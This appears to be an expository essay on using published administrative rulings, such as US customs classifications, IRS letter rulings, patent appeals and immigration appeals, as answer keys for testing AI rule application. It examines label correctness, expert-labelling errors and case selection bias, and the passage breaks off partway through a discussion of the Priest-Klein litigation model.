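# Administrative ruling archives as ground truth for testing AI rule application

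## What ruling archives contain and how they can test an AI system

Government agencies routinely apply written rules to particular cases. A customs officer decides which tariff category covers an imported product, a government tax lawyer decides how a statute applies to a planned merger, and a patent examiner decides whether an invention qualifies for a patent. Many agencies publish these decisions, usually with reasons. A *ruling* is a written decision in which an agency applies its rules to one set of facts, and a *ruling archive* is an agency's searchable collection of rulings. Some archives go back decades, and the largest hold well over 100,000 documents.

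Researchers have begun to use these archives to test AI, particularly large language models. Agencies already use AI for work that consists largely of applying rules. For example, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) has acknowledged using AI tools in deciding cases (Afsharrad 2026, *ImmigrationReason*). An archive contains real cases with their official answers, so it can be used to measure how often such a tool is right.

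### Facts, rules and outcome

A ruling contains facts, rules and an outcome. The facts might describe a product and its materials, a taxpayer's planned transaction, or a scientist's prizes and publications. The rules are usually a statute or regulation, plus official notes on how to read it. The outcome may be a number, a yes or no, or an order that disposes of an appeal. Most rulings also include reasoning, from a sentence to many pages long, that links the rules to the outcome.

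A researcher can turn a ruling into a test question by removing the outcome and the reasoning that reveals it, then asking the model to determine the outcome from what remains. The researcher grades the model's answer against the agency's. A test answer is an *authority label* if it comes from the body legally empowered to decide the case, and an *expert label* if specialists hired to build the test wrote it.

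Real documents mix these parts together, so Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had to separate them to build *PILOT-Bench*, a test based on patent appeals. A published appeal decision contains the patent applicant's arguments, the findings of the examiner who refused the patent, and the opinion of the board that heard the appeal. The researchers used a language model to label every sentence as belonging to one of these three parts or as background facts. They then withheld the board's opinion, which averaged 820 words, and gave the tested models only the two sides' positions, about 300 words each.

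PILOT-Bench also withholds parts of a ruling other than the outcome and asks the system to supply them. One task is to name the sections of patent law in dispute, another is to predict which procedural regulations the board would cite, and a third is to predict the board's decision from six broad outcomes or 23 finer ones. Jang and colleagues left out the step that lawyers call application, in which the decider connects the rule to the facts, because choosing a label from a list cannot capture it.

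A test builder also has to decide how much of the rulebook to give the model. If the model receives only the facts, it must remember the rules or look them up, so a low score might reflect mainly poor recall rather than poor reasoning. Supplying the relevant provisions means the model only has to apply them.

### Five archives

The Customs Rulings Online Search System (CROSS) is an archive of rulings by US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). Most requests from importers and other interested parties are about a product's tariff classification, origin or value, though some concern vessels or intellectual property. An importer can file online with the National Commodity Specialist Division, and CBP assigns the request to a specialist in that type of goods, who may want to see a sample. The archive has separate Headquarters and New York collections and, according to CBP (2022), links each ruling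 to any later ruling that modified or revoked it.

CBP's *Automated Systems and Operational Support*, a web page from October 2012, lists a total of 174,341 searchable rulings in CROSS, 293 of them new in the latest update. CBP's *Administrative Rulings* (2025), a statement for the White House budget office, estimates that the agency receives 3,628 requests to the commodity specialists, 262 to headquarters and 100 appeals each year. Those figures cover all subjects, and some requests never become published rulings. If even half the requests became published rulings, at a steady rate, CROSS would have passed 200,000 rulings by late 2026.

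According to the same statement, a requester typically spends 20 hours preparing a request, and CBP allows 46 staff hours to review and process it. Those staff hours come to about $3,900 at CBP's average wage, so 10,000 new rulings would cost the government nearly $39 million. A test builder can get existing rulings from CROSS for free. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes one dataset of these rulings, ATLAS, which contains 18,731 of them, with a portion held back for testing models.

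The European Union's counterpart is Binding Tariff Information. A trader who plans an import or export applies to the customs authority of the country where the business is based or where the goods will enter or leave. Each type of product needs its own application, with a detailed description and, if possible, pictures or samples. National officials decide, and the decision is generally valid throughout the EU for three years. The public database described in the European Commission's *European Binding Tariff Information (EBTI)* holds all decisions, including expired and otherwise invalid ones, with confidential information protected. A firm that wants to stay covered after its decision expires has to apply again, so some new decisions in the archive are for products that already had one.

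The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also issues rulings. A taxpayer who is planning, say, a company reorganisation can pay a fee, set out the facts and ask how the law applies. Lawyers in the agency's Office of Chief Counsel answer with a *letter ruling*. The IRS releases these letters in regular batches after deleting names and other identifying details, often replacing them with placeholders such as "Company X" and "Date 1". The outcome is a paragraph or more of legal conclusions, which someone has to condense before a computer can mark an answer against it.

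Patent applicants get decisions at two levels. An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office reviews the application and issues an *office action*, a reasoned written decision on whether the claimed invention meets the legal conditions. Millions of these exist, and the public can read most of them once the office publishes the application. After a final rejection, the applicant may appeal to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board (PTAB). The applicant files a brief, the examiner answers, the applicant may reply, and the board issues a written decision. The board decides thousands of these appeals a year. For 2009 to 2024, Jang and colleagues gathered the full text of 25,000 decisions and about 170,000 records describing PTAB proceedings. They matched about 18,000 appeals to the text of the patent documents in question.

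The Administrative Appeals Office (AAO) reviews immigration petitions that USCIS officers have denied, looking at each case afresh. Its decisions follow a fixed layout: a short summary, the law, the analysis and the order. Afsharrad collected 12,375 of them, dated from 2005 to March 2026. They come from only two visa categories, one for people of "extraordinary ability" and one that includes skilled workers who want the usual job-offer requirement waived in the national interest. The full archive is larger because the AAO also handles many other kinds of case. The AAO dismissed or rejected 83.8 percent of the collected cases, sent 7.9 percent back to the original office and sustained 5.4 percent.

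Each of those outcomes involves smaller findings. A person who claims extraordinary ability must meet at least three of ten criteria, such as awards, original contributions and having judged the work of others, and the AAO then weighs the record as a whole. Afsharrad's dataset lists 45,290 findings on individual criteria, any of which could be a test question. In about a fifth of them, the AAO declined to decide whether the criterion was met because something else had already settled the case, so a test would need a third answer besides yes and no.

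### HS codes and the General Interpretive Rules

Customs classification is the simplest of the five tests because the input is a product description and the output is a number. The number comes from the Harmonized System (HS), a catalogue of traded goods that the World Customs Organization (WCO) maintains and more than 200 customs administrations use. The US International Trade Commission (USITC) describes the HS as a structure of sections, chapters, four-digit headings and six-digit subheadings, plus general rules of interpretation and legal notes. There are 21 sections, chapters numbered up to 97, and about 1,200 headings. The first six digits of a product's *HS code* are the same worldwide, and countries then add their own digits, for a total of up to ten in the United States.

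Plenty of products fit the words of more than one heading. Six General Interpretive Rules settle which heading wins. Bangladesh Customs' *General Rules for the Interpretation of the Harmonized System* has the text of the opening rules, and the legal research site Lexploria reproduces several of the later ones. In outline:

- **Rule 1.** The classifier goes by "the terms of the headings and any relative Section or Chapter Notes". The titles of chapters are there for convenience and have no legal effect.
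- **Rule 2.** Among other things, an unfinished article counts as the finished one if it already has the finished article's essential character.
- **Rule 3.** This rule is for goods that still fit two or more headings. (a) A specific description beats a general one. (b) If that does not decide the matter, a mixture or composite article goes where the material or component that gives it its essential character would go. (c) If that fails too, the heading that comes last in numerical order wins.
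- **Rule 4.** Goods that fit nowhere go with the goods they most resemble.
- **Rule 5.** Camera cases, instrument cases and similar containers have provisions of their own.
- **Rule 6.** The same reasoning starts over one level down, among the subheadings of the chosen heading.

The USITC's *Tariff Affairs FAQs* advises importers to start at the broadest level of classification. For a purebred dog imported for breeding, the importer opens the chapter on live animals and compares only the four-digit headings to find the one that covers the dog most specifically, then moves on to the remaining digits.

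Most goods are harder to classify than the dog. Zhang and colleagues give the example of plastic filament 1.75 millimetres thick, made of polylactic acid. The tariff has a subheading for polylactic acid, 3907.70, and someone who considers only the material will stop there. But the notes to the plastics chapter give priority to form, so the filament belongs in heading 39.16, with other plastic monofilament. The classifier has to consider several questions together (what the product is made of, how far it has been processed, what it does, whether it is a part or a whole) and determine which takes priority in this part of the tariff. In the researchers' view, the difficulty is not one of knowledge, since the tariff text and notes run to a few thousand pages at most.

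### From a foot warmer to a code

In July 2026 CBP published ruling HQ H324253, on electric foot warmers. *CBP Revises Classification of Foot Warmers, Bed Frames, Medical Devices* (2026), a bulletin from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the warmers as having outer faces of pure polyester and a pocket for the feet, which the user can warm while sitting or standing. A removable 120-volt controller on the cord has four temperature settings.

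Two headings could apply. Heading 8516 covers electric heating appliances, and the duty on the relevant line is 2.7 percent. Heading 6307 covers made-up textile articles that have no heading of their own, and the duty is 7 percent. On a $100,000 shipment, the importer would pay $2,700 under the first heading and $7,000 under the second.

Judged by the headings alone, 8516 looks right. The thing plugs in and gets warm. But Rule 1 also brings in the chapter notes, and Note 1(a) to Chapter 85, in the WCO's 2017 text, excludes electrically warmed "blankets, bed pads, foot-muffs or the like" and any other electrically warmed articles "worn on or about the person". CBP reasoned that people wear these warmers on or about the person, so the whole of Chapter 85 is closed to them, heading 8516 included. (The word "foot-muffs" might seem to do the job more directly, but the ground that STR reports is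 the wearing.)

The note rules out one candidate but doesn't determine the right one. CBP then observed that the pocketed textile part makes up the bulk of the warmer, accounts for its appearance and is indispensable to its function. Those considerations go into deciding essential character under Rule 3(b). CBP used the term explicitly in a companion ruling on upholstered bed frames, which it excluded from the category of wooden furniture because hardly any wood is visible. It classified the foot warmers by their textile part under heading 6307, with the final code 6307.90.98. The first two digits are the chapter, the first four the heading and the first six the international subheading. The last two are specific to the United States.

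As a test question, this would give the warmer's description and ask for its code. A model that considered only the headings would answer 8516.79, very likely with a fluent justification. Zhang and colleagues describe this kind of error: language models tend to analyze one aspect of a product correctly but overlook a rule that gives priority to another. The structure of the code also lets a marker give partial credit. An answer that begins with 6307.90 but has the wrong remaining digits gets the international part right and misses only a national subdivision, whereas 8516.79 is in the wrong chapter.

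Because so much of the text is common to all countries, the same dispute arises elsewhere. The Canadian International Trade Tribunal heard an appeal over heating pads imported in September 1993. The customs authority had classified them under 6307.90.99, and the importer wanted 8516.79.99. They disagreed about whether Note 1(a) to Chapter 85 described the pads.

### Exams, puzzles and court cases

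An exam writer usually knows the answer first and chooses facts that lead to it. The facts in a ruling come from someone who needed an answer, or who hoped the agency would confirm the one they preferred. Some of those facts are irrelevant, and nobody has marked which. HSCodeComp, a test of 632 products from an online marketplace, falls between an exam and an archive because its product listings are real but e-commerce specialists supplied the codes. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 226 cases in which their own system disagreed with those codes at six digits, and they suspected that a fair number of the codes break the HS rules. Such findings are one reason to prefer answers from the customs authority itself.

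A test designer can avoid the problem by inventing a puzzle with its own rules. Suppose that holders of a blue card may enter a building after six unless they bring a guest, and that Anna has a blue card and a guest. The answer follows by logic, and the designer can produce a thousand variations in an afternoon, none of which can have appeared in a model's training data. But such puzzles lack wording like "or the like" and "essential character". Logic cannot settle whether a person *wears* a pocket that holds both feet, and the foot-warmer ruling depended on that question.

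Court judgments do have that kind of wording, and most test collections for legal AI draw on them. Afsharrad thinks this neglects agencies, which decide vastly more cases than the federal courts do. A lawsuit often depends on what actually happened, and a judge may have to resolve several disputes in one opinion and sometimes reshapes the law. In a customs or tax ruling, the agency normally accepts the facts as the requester states them and answers a narrow question about them. Patent and immigration appeals are closer to litigation, because someone is contesting an earlier decision. But the PTAB and the AAO repeatedly apply a small set of provisions in documents with the same layout, which makes it easier to compare cases.

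### The argument for archives

The case for testing AI systems on ruling archives comes down to an argument with five premises.

1. **Correct label.** The outcome that the agency published is the right answer under its rules.
2. **Representative cases.** The cases in the archive resemble the cases in which people would use the AI system.
3. **Unseen answer.** The model has not come across the ruling or its outcome, either in training or during the test.
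4. **Agreement among officials.** Another official with the same facts and the same rules would have reached the same outcome.
5. **Stable rules.** The rules, and the accepted reading of them, are the same at the time of the test as they were at the time of the ruling.

If all five hold, the share of rulings that a system matches measures how well it applies the agency's rules to the cases that matter. Suppose a model answers 6307.90.98 for the foot warmers. That counts as a success only if CBP classified them correctly, and as evidence of skill only if the model did not get the answer from the Customs Bulletin. A wrong answer is weak evidence against the model if half of CBP's own specialists would have chosen 8516, or if the model used a different version of the tariff from the one CBP applied. Neither result shows how well the model would classify an importer's everyday shipments unless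 the products that people ask CBP about are similar to the ones they do not.

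## When an official ruling counts as the correct answer

CBP's ruling on the electric foot warmers required the importer to declare them under 6307.90.98 and pay 7 percent duty. If CBP misread the note about articles worn on or about the person, a different code would be correct under the tariff's own rules, but the importer would still owe the 7 percent, at least until the agency or a court changed the ruling.

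The premise that the official label is correct can mean two things. The ruling may have *constitutive authority*, meaning that the answer is correct because the agency gave it. Or it may have *evidential authority*, meaning that the rules determine the answer and the ruling is good evidence of it, because people who know the rules examined the case. Either kind of authority can exist without the other. A careless official's decision may bind everyone concerned but be weak evidence of what the rules require. A retired customs specialist's opinion may well be right, although it binds nobody.

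### Final but fallible

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained the difference with a game in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). At first the players keep score themselves. They apply the scoring rule honestly and usually agree, but they sometimes get it wrong. Then they appoint a scorer whose decisions are final, which settles disputes. The scoring rule stays the same, and the scorer's job is to apply it. If the ball crosses the line and the scorer fails to notice, the goal doesn't count, but the scorer has made a mistake.

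Hart contrasted this with a game he called "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses, so the scorer cannot make a mistake. Players can only guess in advance what the scorer will do. Hart thought law resembles the first game, provided that officials mostly try to follow the rules. Players can tolerate occasional bad calls, but if the scorer regularly ignored the rule and everyone accepted it, they would be playing a different game.

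Hart did not think that rules settle every case. Law works through general classes of people, acts and things, and someone has to recognise a particular object as a member of a class. Most objects are easy to classify, but some fall at the uncertain edge of a word's meaning, and the official has to choose whether the word applies. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* points out that Hart accepted that judges have some discretion and denied only that all judging is scorer's discretion.

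Justice Robert Jackson of the US Supreme Court made a similar point about judges in *Brown v. Allen* (1953), where prisoners convicted in state courts asked federal courts to review their convictions. He observed that whenever one court reviews another, it reverses some decisions because judges see things differently, and that this does not prove the higher court does better justice. He wrote that the justices were "infallible only because we are final", and thought that a court above the Supreme Court would reverse many of the Supreme Court's own reversals.

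A test of rule application has to treat rulings as evidence of the correct answer. If the rulings recorded only officials' discretion, the model would have no rule to apply, and its score would measure only how well it predicts officials. An importer budgeting for duty wants that prediction, because the importer needs to know what CBP will decide, right or wrong. A test built for that purpose can use the rulings as its answer key without asking whether they are correct. But an agency that wants AI to check its officials' work needs to know how often the model is right when the official is wrong.

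If a model and an agency each apply the rules correctly in 90 percent of cases, they agree 80 percent of the time when their errors never fall on the same case, and 100 percent of the time when they make identical errors on the same cases. The model's score can therefore vary by 20 points with no change in how well it applies the rules. Training a model on the agency's past rulings pushes it towards the higher score, because it learns the agency's habitual errors as well as its correct decisions.

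### The day planners

A dispute over day planners raised the legal question of how good customs rulings are as evidence. The Mead Corporation imported the planners, which were ring binders with a calendar, pages for daily notes, an address section and a notepad. The larger models also had a plastic ruler and a diskette holder. The planners fell under tariff subheading 4820.10, which covered notebooks, diaries and similar articles, and the dispute was about the next two digits. Bound diaries fell under 4820.10.20 and carried a 4 percent duty, while "other" articles fell under 4820.10.40 and were duty-free.

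Between 1989 and 1993 the US Customs Service, CBP's predecessor, repeatedly treated day planners as "other". In January 1993 its headquarters instead classified Mead's planners as bound diaries, with little explanation. Mead protested, and in October 1994 headquarters issued a fuller letter (HQ 955937 in the U.S. Department of Justice's later brief, *United States v. The Mead Corp*). Customs had consulted the Oxford English Dictionary, which defines a diary both as a record of the day's events and as a book with printed dates for memoranda. It chose to include the second sense because that matched commercial usage. It also counted a ring binder as a binding, citing an official note that mentions metal and plastic fittings.

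Mead sued, and the Court of International Trade, which hears customs disputes, sided with Customs in 1998. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court above it, reversed in 1999 and gave the Customs ruling no weight. The government then asked the Supreme Court how much weight courts owe such rulings.

Two older cases differ on how much weight a court gives an agency's reading of a statute. Under *Chevron* (1984), a court had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administered, even if the judges would have read it differently. This came close to constitutive authority, because the agency's choice fixed the law within the range of reasonable readings. Under *Skidmore* (1944), a court treats the agency's view as evidence and gives it more weight the more careful, well reasoned and consistent it is.

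The U.S. Supreme Court (2001) ruled eight to one that *Skidmore* applies to customs rulings. It found no sign that Congress had meant the ruling letters to have the force of law. Customs generally issued them without inviting public comment and told other importers not to rely on them, and the trade court could review any classification independently. Forty-six offices were also issuing 10,000 to 15,000 classification rulings a year, and the Court called the idea that all of these made law "simply self-refuting". But the justices accepted that Customs had specialised experience with a very detailed tariff, which might make a particular ruling persuasive. They sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether this one was.

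In *The Mead Corporation, Plaintiff-appellant, v. United States, Defendant-appellee*, Rader (2002) wrote for the Federal Circuit, which rejected Customs's classification of the planners as bound diaries. Rader wrote that a diary records events after they happen and has room for more than a word or phrase, while most of the planners had two blank lines for each hour, under the word "Appointments". The planners also weren't bound, because a bound book has permanently fastened pages. Rader reasoned that if any fastening counted as binding, no diary could be unbound. The court acknowledged Customs's expertise and its consistency since 1993, but still returned the planners to the "other" category, free of duty.

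A test question drawn from the 1994 ruling would count 4820.10.20 as correct and 4820.10.40 as wrong, although Customs had used 4820.10.40 until 1993 and the courts restored it in 2002. Officials wrote that ruling with the importer's objections in front of them, but most customs rulings get less attention. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that the typical letter describes the goods and states their category and duty with little or no reasoning. That may be enough for an easy product, but it leaves a test builder nothing to check the label against.

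### When a court's reading becomes part of the rules

A later planner case shows that constitutive authority exists in customs law, though at a different level. In December 2020, Blue Sky imported spiral-bound weekly planners, which it called calendars and CBP classified as "other" under 4820.10.40. In 2024 the trade court rejected both answers and called them diaries, reasoning that people use diaries to plan ahead as well as to look back.

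That reading has some support in ordinary English, but the trade court was not free to adopt it. Chen (2025), writing for the Federal Circuit in *Blue Sky the Color of Imagination, LLC v. United States*, explained that the meaning of a tariff term is a question of law, and that the 2002 Mead decision had already settled that a diary is retrospective. The trade court had objected that the Mead judges overlooked relevant explanatory notes. Chen replied that it could not depart from their reading even if their analysis was incomplete. Officials and lower courts now apply the appeals court's definition, so a model that relies on the dictionary and ignores the case law would be using the wrong rules.

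Ruling letters have no such effect. When the case returned to the trade court, Blue Sky cited a CBP letter from July 2025 that classified another company's weekly organisers as calendars. Restani (2026), in *Blue Sky the Color of Imagination, LLC v. United States*, declined to defer to it because CBP had given no explanation and had limited the letter to its own facts. The judge looked at how people would use the planners. More than two-thirds of the pages were weekly spreads with 8 to 11 lines a day for writing, so the planners belonged in heading 4820, probably under 4820.10.40, as CBP had originally decided. Restani did not find the July 2025 letter wrong but gave it very little weight as evidence, whereas a test builder who collected CBP's letters would give it the same weight as any other label.

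By then the Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which held that judges must use their own judgment to find a statute's "single, best meaning". They may still use the agency's reading as guidance, as under *Skidmore*, especially if the agency adopted it early and has kept to it. The decision changed little for customs ruling letters, which had not received *Chevron* deference since 2001. Restani weighed them by the same factors the Federal Circuit had used in 2002. The decision matters more for formal customs regulations, which did receive that deference.

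For testing AI, the decision favours the evidential view, because American courts now assume that a statutory question has a right answer and that an agency can get it wrong. Congress can still give an agency discretion over a question, however, and courts then mainly check that the agency stayed within its limits.

### Whom a ruling binds

Under the regulations quoted in the Mead case, a customs ruling bound all customs staff until the agency changed it, but only for goods identical to the sample or description. Staff could cite the ruling's principle in later cases with the same circumstances. An importer who disagrees with a classification can protest and then sue in the trade court, which presumes that Customs was right but hears new arguments and decides on its own record.

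According to the European Commission's *Binding Tariff Information Quick Info*, an EU tariff decision binds the customs authorities of every member state and the trader who asked for it. The trader must declare the decision at the border even if it was unwelcome, and has no right to comment before the authority decides but can appeal afterwards. When national authorities cannot settle a disagreement about classification within 90 days, they refer it to the Commission, which can suspend new decisions on the goods and ask countries to revoke old ones. The Commission describes some of the decisions it acts on as "incorrect", so a decision can be binding in all 27 member states and still be wrong.

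Tax letter rulings have the narrowest reach. Under section 6110(k)(3) of the US tax code, nobody may use or cite one as precedent unless the Treasury makes an exception by regulation. The taxpayer who obtained the letter can generally rely on it if the facts were as stated, but another taxpayer planning the same transaction cannot. This bar applies to legal argument, so researchers can still use the letters as labels. The letters can also be good evidence of how the tax authorities read the statute. The Supreme Court used private rulings this way in *Hanover Bank v. Commissioner* (1962), before Congress enacted the bar, even though it held that taxpayers could not rely on rulings issued to others.

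Almost all AAO decisions are "non-precedent", meaning that they apply existing law to one petition and do not bind officers in later ones. The government designates a few as binding precedents. One of these, *Matter of Dhanasar* (2016), set out the three-part test for waiving the job-offer requirement in the national interest, so here the AAO applies a test it wrote. The statute lets the government grant the waiver when it "deems" this to be in the national interest, and the government can still use its discretion to refuse an applicant who meets all three parts. This final discretionary step is the closest to Hart's second game. A test builder can avoid it by asking about the individual findings, such as whether the proposed work has national importance.

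In patent cases, one application may have two official answers. An examiner's rejection stands unless the applicant gets it overturned, and the Patent Trial and Appeal Board's decision on appeal binds the examiner in that case. The board's decision is the natural label because it has greater legal force and comes from a panel of judges who have heard from both sides. However, the board only reviews the rejections before it in light of the applicant's arguments. An affirmance means the applicant failed to show that the examiner was wrong, and after a reversal the examiner may still find another reason to refuse the patent. "Reversed" is therefore a poor label for whether the invention is patentable, and a better one for whether the examiner's stated reasons held up against the applicant's objections.

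### Labels from hired experts

If officials can be wrong, a test builder might prefer to pay specialists to assign the answers. Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025) did this for the 632 marketplace products in *HSCODECOMP*, partly to avoid public rulings that models might already have seen. Two specialists in customs codes read each product's web page, extracted its main features and searched CROSS for a ruling on a similar product. They very rarely found one, so they usually worked through written decision rules and assigned a ten-digit code themselves.

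If the two codes matched, the researchers accepted the answer. If not, a senior tariff expert chose between them, and the researchers dropped any product for which neither code was valid. This removed some of the hardest products, or at least those on which the experts did worst. Another senior expert, who had taken no part in the first round, relabelled a random tenth of the products and disagreed with 2 percent of the existing codes.

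A tenth of 632 is about 63 products, so 2 percent means roughly one disagreement. With a sample that small, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 8.5 percent. The check also measured whether reviewers agreed, not whether they were correct. If specialists on the same project learned the same shortcut, a new reviewer who also uses it will confirm every mistake it causes.

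The later audit by Zhang and colleagues suggests that many of the codes are wrong. For each of the 226 products where their system disagreed with the label, they gave a separate language model the tariff notes and asked it which code the rules supported. An expert with customs training then confirmed or overrode the model's judgment. The system's code had better support in 96 cases and the published label in 34. In 83 cases the expert thought professionals could reasonably disagree, and the other 13 had faulty data, such as a product description that contradicted its code.

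Some of the reported errors are easy to see. One label put denim jeans among knitted trousers, though denim is woven. Another put a polyester flag under printed matter. A third put Nike running shoes in a leftover category for textile footwear, though an adjacent subheading covers sports shoes, including training shoes.

Others are less clear, including the audit's main worked example. The listing reads "50 pcs HD hydrogel film for all phones", followed by selling points and the material, thermoplastic polyurethane. The experts labelled this 3926.90, for other articles of plastics. The system chose 3919.90, which covers self-adhesive plastic sheets and film. If the film is self-adhesive, the system's code is better supported. Zhang and colleagues cite Rule 3(a), which favours the most specific description, but the rule would hardly be needed, because a heading for "other" articles covers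 only what the more specific headings leave out. Within heading 3919, the code would be 3919.90 because the film does not come in narrow rolls, which have their own subheading.

But the quoted listing does not describe the film as self-adhesive. The system added that detail when it turned the description into a list of features, and the whole classification depends on it. The detail may be correct, since many hydrogel films stick to a screen without glue. If this one doesn't stick that way, heading 39.19 does not apply and the experts' label becomes much more plausible. The audit treats the case as an error in applying the tariff, but it may be a disagreement about the product. CBP can check such a detail by asking the importer for a sample.

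The audit has other weaknesses. The system's seven developers ran it. Three of them work for Chinese customs, which gives them relevant expertise but does not make them neutral about their own software. Only one human expert reviewed each case, and that expert saw the language model's verdict first and may have leaned towards it. In two of the published examples where the label was judged correct, a wire filter basket and a bicycle padlock, the printed explanation supports the system's code instead. For the padlock, the system chose 8301.10, and the explanation is that 8301.10 is the subheading for padlocks.

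The audit also did not cover the 406 products on which the system and the label agreed. Some of those shared answers could be wrong, yet each counts as a success in the "corrected" accuracy of 85.8 percent that Zhang and colleagues report. That figure also treats the 96 cases in the system's favour and the 13 with faulty data as correct, but it does not match their own counts.

| Which answers count as correct | Number out of 632 | Accuracy | Published figure |
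|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Matches with the label | 406 | 64.2% | 64.2% |
| Also the 96 in the system's favour | 502 | 79.4% | none |
| Also the 13 with faulty data | 515 | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| Also the 83 open cases | 598 | 94.6% | 96.2% |

Even 81.5 percent is too high, because questions with contradictory product descriptions should be discarded rather than counted as correct answers. Still, the labels would have a high error rate even if much of the audit were wrong. The 96 cases are 15 percent of the test. If an independent reviewer rejected half of them, the remaining 48 would still put the error rate at 7.6 percent, nearly four times what the 2 percent disagreement suggested.

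In the 83 open cases, official rulings have an advantage that better experts could not supply. One case is a control board for an LG washing machine, which was labeled as an electrical control panel but which the system classified as a washing-machine part. The auditors thought precedent supported both classifications. An expert could defend either one, so a model that disagreed with the expert would not obviously be wrong. If CBP ruled on the board, its importer would at least have one code to use. Without such a ruling, a fair test would accept both answers or leave the question out.

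## Which cases end up in an archive

Most goods enter the United States without a ruling. The importer declares a tariff code, customs officers usually accept it, and nobody writes down the reasons. *Selection* is the process that determines which cases receive a published ruling. If selection favours some kinds of case, a model's score on the archive can differ from its score on an agency's everyday work, even when every ruling in the archive is correct.

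### Who asks for a ruling

An importer gains most from a customs ruling when the right code is doubtful and a lot of duty depends on it. The two candidate codes for the foot warmers differed by 4.3 percentage points of duty. A request typically takes 20 hours. If each hour costs the importer $100, the request can save money only on shipments worth more than about $46,500. An importer who already pays the lower rate may prefer not to ask, since the ruling could raise it.

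CROSS therefore covers the tariff unevenly. In *ATLAS*, Yuvraj and Devarakonda (2025) found that the rulings in their dataset covered only 2,992 of the well over 10,000 ten-digit codes in the US tariff. They take frequent rulings as a sign that a category is in demand or ambiguous, and missing codes as a sign that it is stable or rarely used. They drew their 200 test rulings at random from this collection, so a code's weight in the test depends on how often people asked about it rather than how much trade it covers.

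The IRS charges much more. Under its 2026 procedure, the standard fee for a letter ruling is $43,700, but a taxpayer with a gross income under $400,000 pays $3,450, according to the IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2025). The IRS doubled its fees over about a decade, and requests fell as fees rose, according to *IRS User Fees* (2024), a paper from NTUF, a taxpayer advocacy group.

Large companies can easily afford the fee. *Does Voluntary Private Tax Disclosure Reduce IRS Audit Risk?* (2026) studied US public companies that mentioned letter rulings in their securities filings and found that they were larger and slower-growing than others. Reorganisations accounted for 54 percent of the rulings, and retirement and benefit plans for 9 percent. Companies mostly report rulings that matter to investors, so the study probably overstates the share of big transactions. Still, a test built from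 letter rulings is likely to contain many more corporate spin-offs than an ordinary tax adviser sees.

The IRS also won't rule on hypothetical plans, and it ordinarily declines issues that its examiners or the courts are already considering. It generally refuses "comfort" rulings, which address points that published law already settles clearly. That last restriction doesn't apply to reorganisations and a few related transactions, so the archive can contain easy questions about them but few about anything else.

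These entry rules change over time. In 2013 the IRS stopped ruling on whether such transactions as a whole qualified for tax-free treatment and ruled only on "significant issues" within them (IRS, 2026). It has since resumed ruling on whole transactions, and in May 2026 it announced that it would resume significant-issue rulings as well, according to Bloomberg Law's *IRS Will Restart 'Significant-Issue' Letter Rulings on Spin-Offs* (2026). A model's score could therefore differ between two years of letters just because the IRS accepted different questions.

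### Withdrawing before a refusal

A taxpayer can withdraw a letter ruling request at any time before the IRS signs the letter, and usually knows by then how the IRS will rule. Under the 2026 procedure, an IRS representative contacts the taxpayer within 21 days of the request reaching the responsible branch and, where possible, gives the branch's tentative view. If that view is less than fully favourable, the representative says whether minor changes to the transaction would help. Near the end of the review, the representative tells the taxpayer the conclusion. If it is adverse, the taxpayer has ten days to withdraw the request. If the taxpayer does not withdraw, the IRS normally issues the adverse letter.

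When a taxpayer withdraws a request, the IRS lawyers who handled it generally notify the officials who would examine the taxpayer's return, and may pass on their views, unless the taxpayer has abandoned the transaction or the lawyers had not yet formed an adverse opinion. But no ruling enters the archive, so many of the plans that the IRS would have rejected are missing from it. The archive also includes some plans that taxpayers adjusted until the IRS could approve them.

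Some taxpayers accept an adverse letter anyway. In a review of about 10,000 letters for *Winning by Losing*, Marks (2025) found 473 adverse ones from 1977 to 2024. Marks could attribute only 95 of them to human failings such as apathy or mistakes, and thinks most of the rest were strategic. In 65 cases, the taxpayer probably wanted to provoke a backlash against the IRS or to stop competitors from getting a tax treatment the taxpayer didn't have.

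If those 10,000 letters were typical of the archive, about 4.7 percent of its letters would be adverse, and a program that approved every plan would be right about 95 percent of the time. But it would be useless to a tax adviser, who mainly worries about plans the IRS would reject.

### Appeals and the Priest-Klein argument

The PTAB and the AAO review refusals, so their archives mostly lack the applications that examiners allowed and the petitions that immigration officers approved. Many refusals are missing too, because the applicant gave up, amended the claims or filed again. *The Patent Lottery* (Jang, Zidny and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits its conclusions to appealed applications. Its test also required the full text of every patent involved, and this second round of selection left 7,698 usable appeals out of 18,049.

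Legal scholars have long studied the same problem in courts. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that the lawsuits that reach trial are not a random sample of disputes, because the parties settle the predictable ones. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, explain the model behind the argument. Each dispute is a point on a line, according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. The plaintiff wins every case on one side of the standard and loses every case on the other. Both parties know the standard, but each estimates the position of their own case with some error. They go to trial if

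p − d > (C − S) / J

where p and d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the probability that the plaintiff will win, J is the sum in dispute, and C and S are the two sides' combined costs of a trial and of a settlement.

The same disagreement about the facts can lead to a trial when the case is close and a settlement when it isn't. Suppose $100,000 is at stake and a trial would cost $20,000 more than a settlement, so the parties go to trial only if their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning differ by more than 20 percentage points. Suppose also that both sides judge the facts with some error, and that the defendant places the case one standard deviation of that error further from liability than the plaintiff does. If the plaintiff places it exactly on the legal standard, the plaintiff sees a 50 percent chance of winning and the defendant sees 16 percent, so they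 go to trial. If the plaintiff places it two standard deviations on the losing side, the estimates are about 2 percent and 0.1 percent, so they settle.

The cases that go to trial therefore cluster around the legal standard, with similar numbers on either side. If both sides have the same amount at stake, the plaintiffs' success rate at trial approaches 50 percent as the parties' estimates become more accurate.

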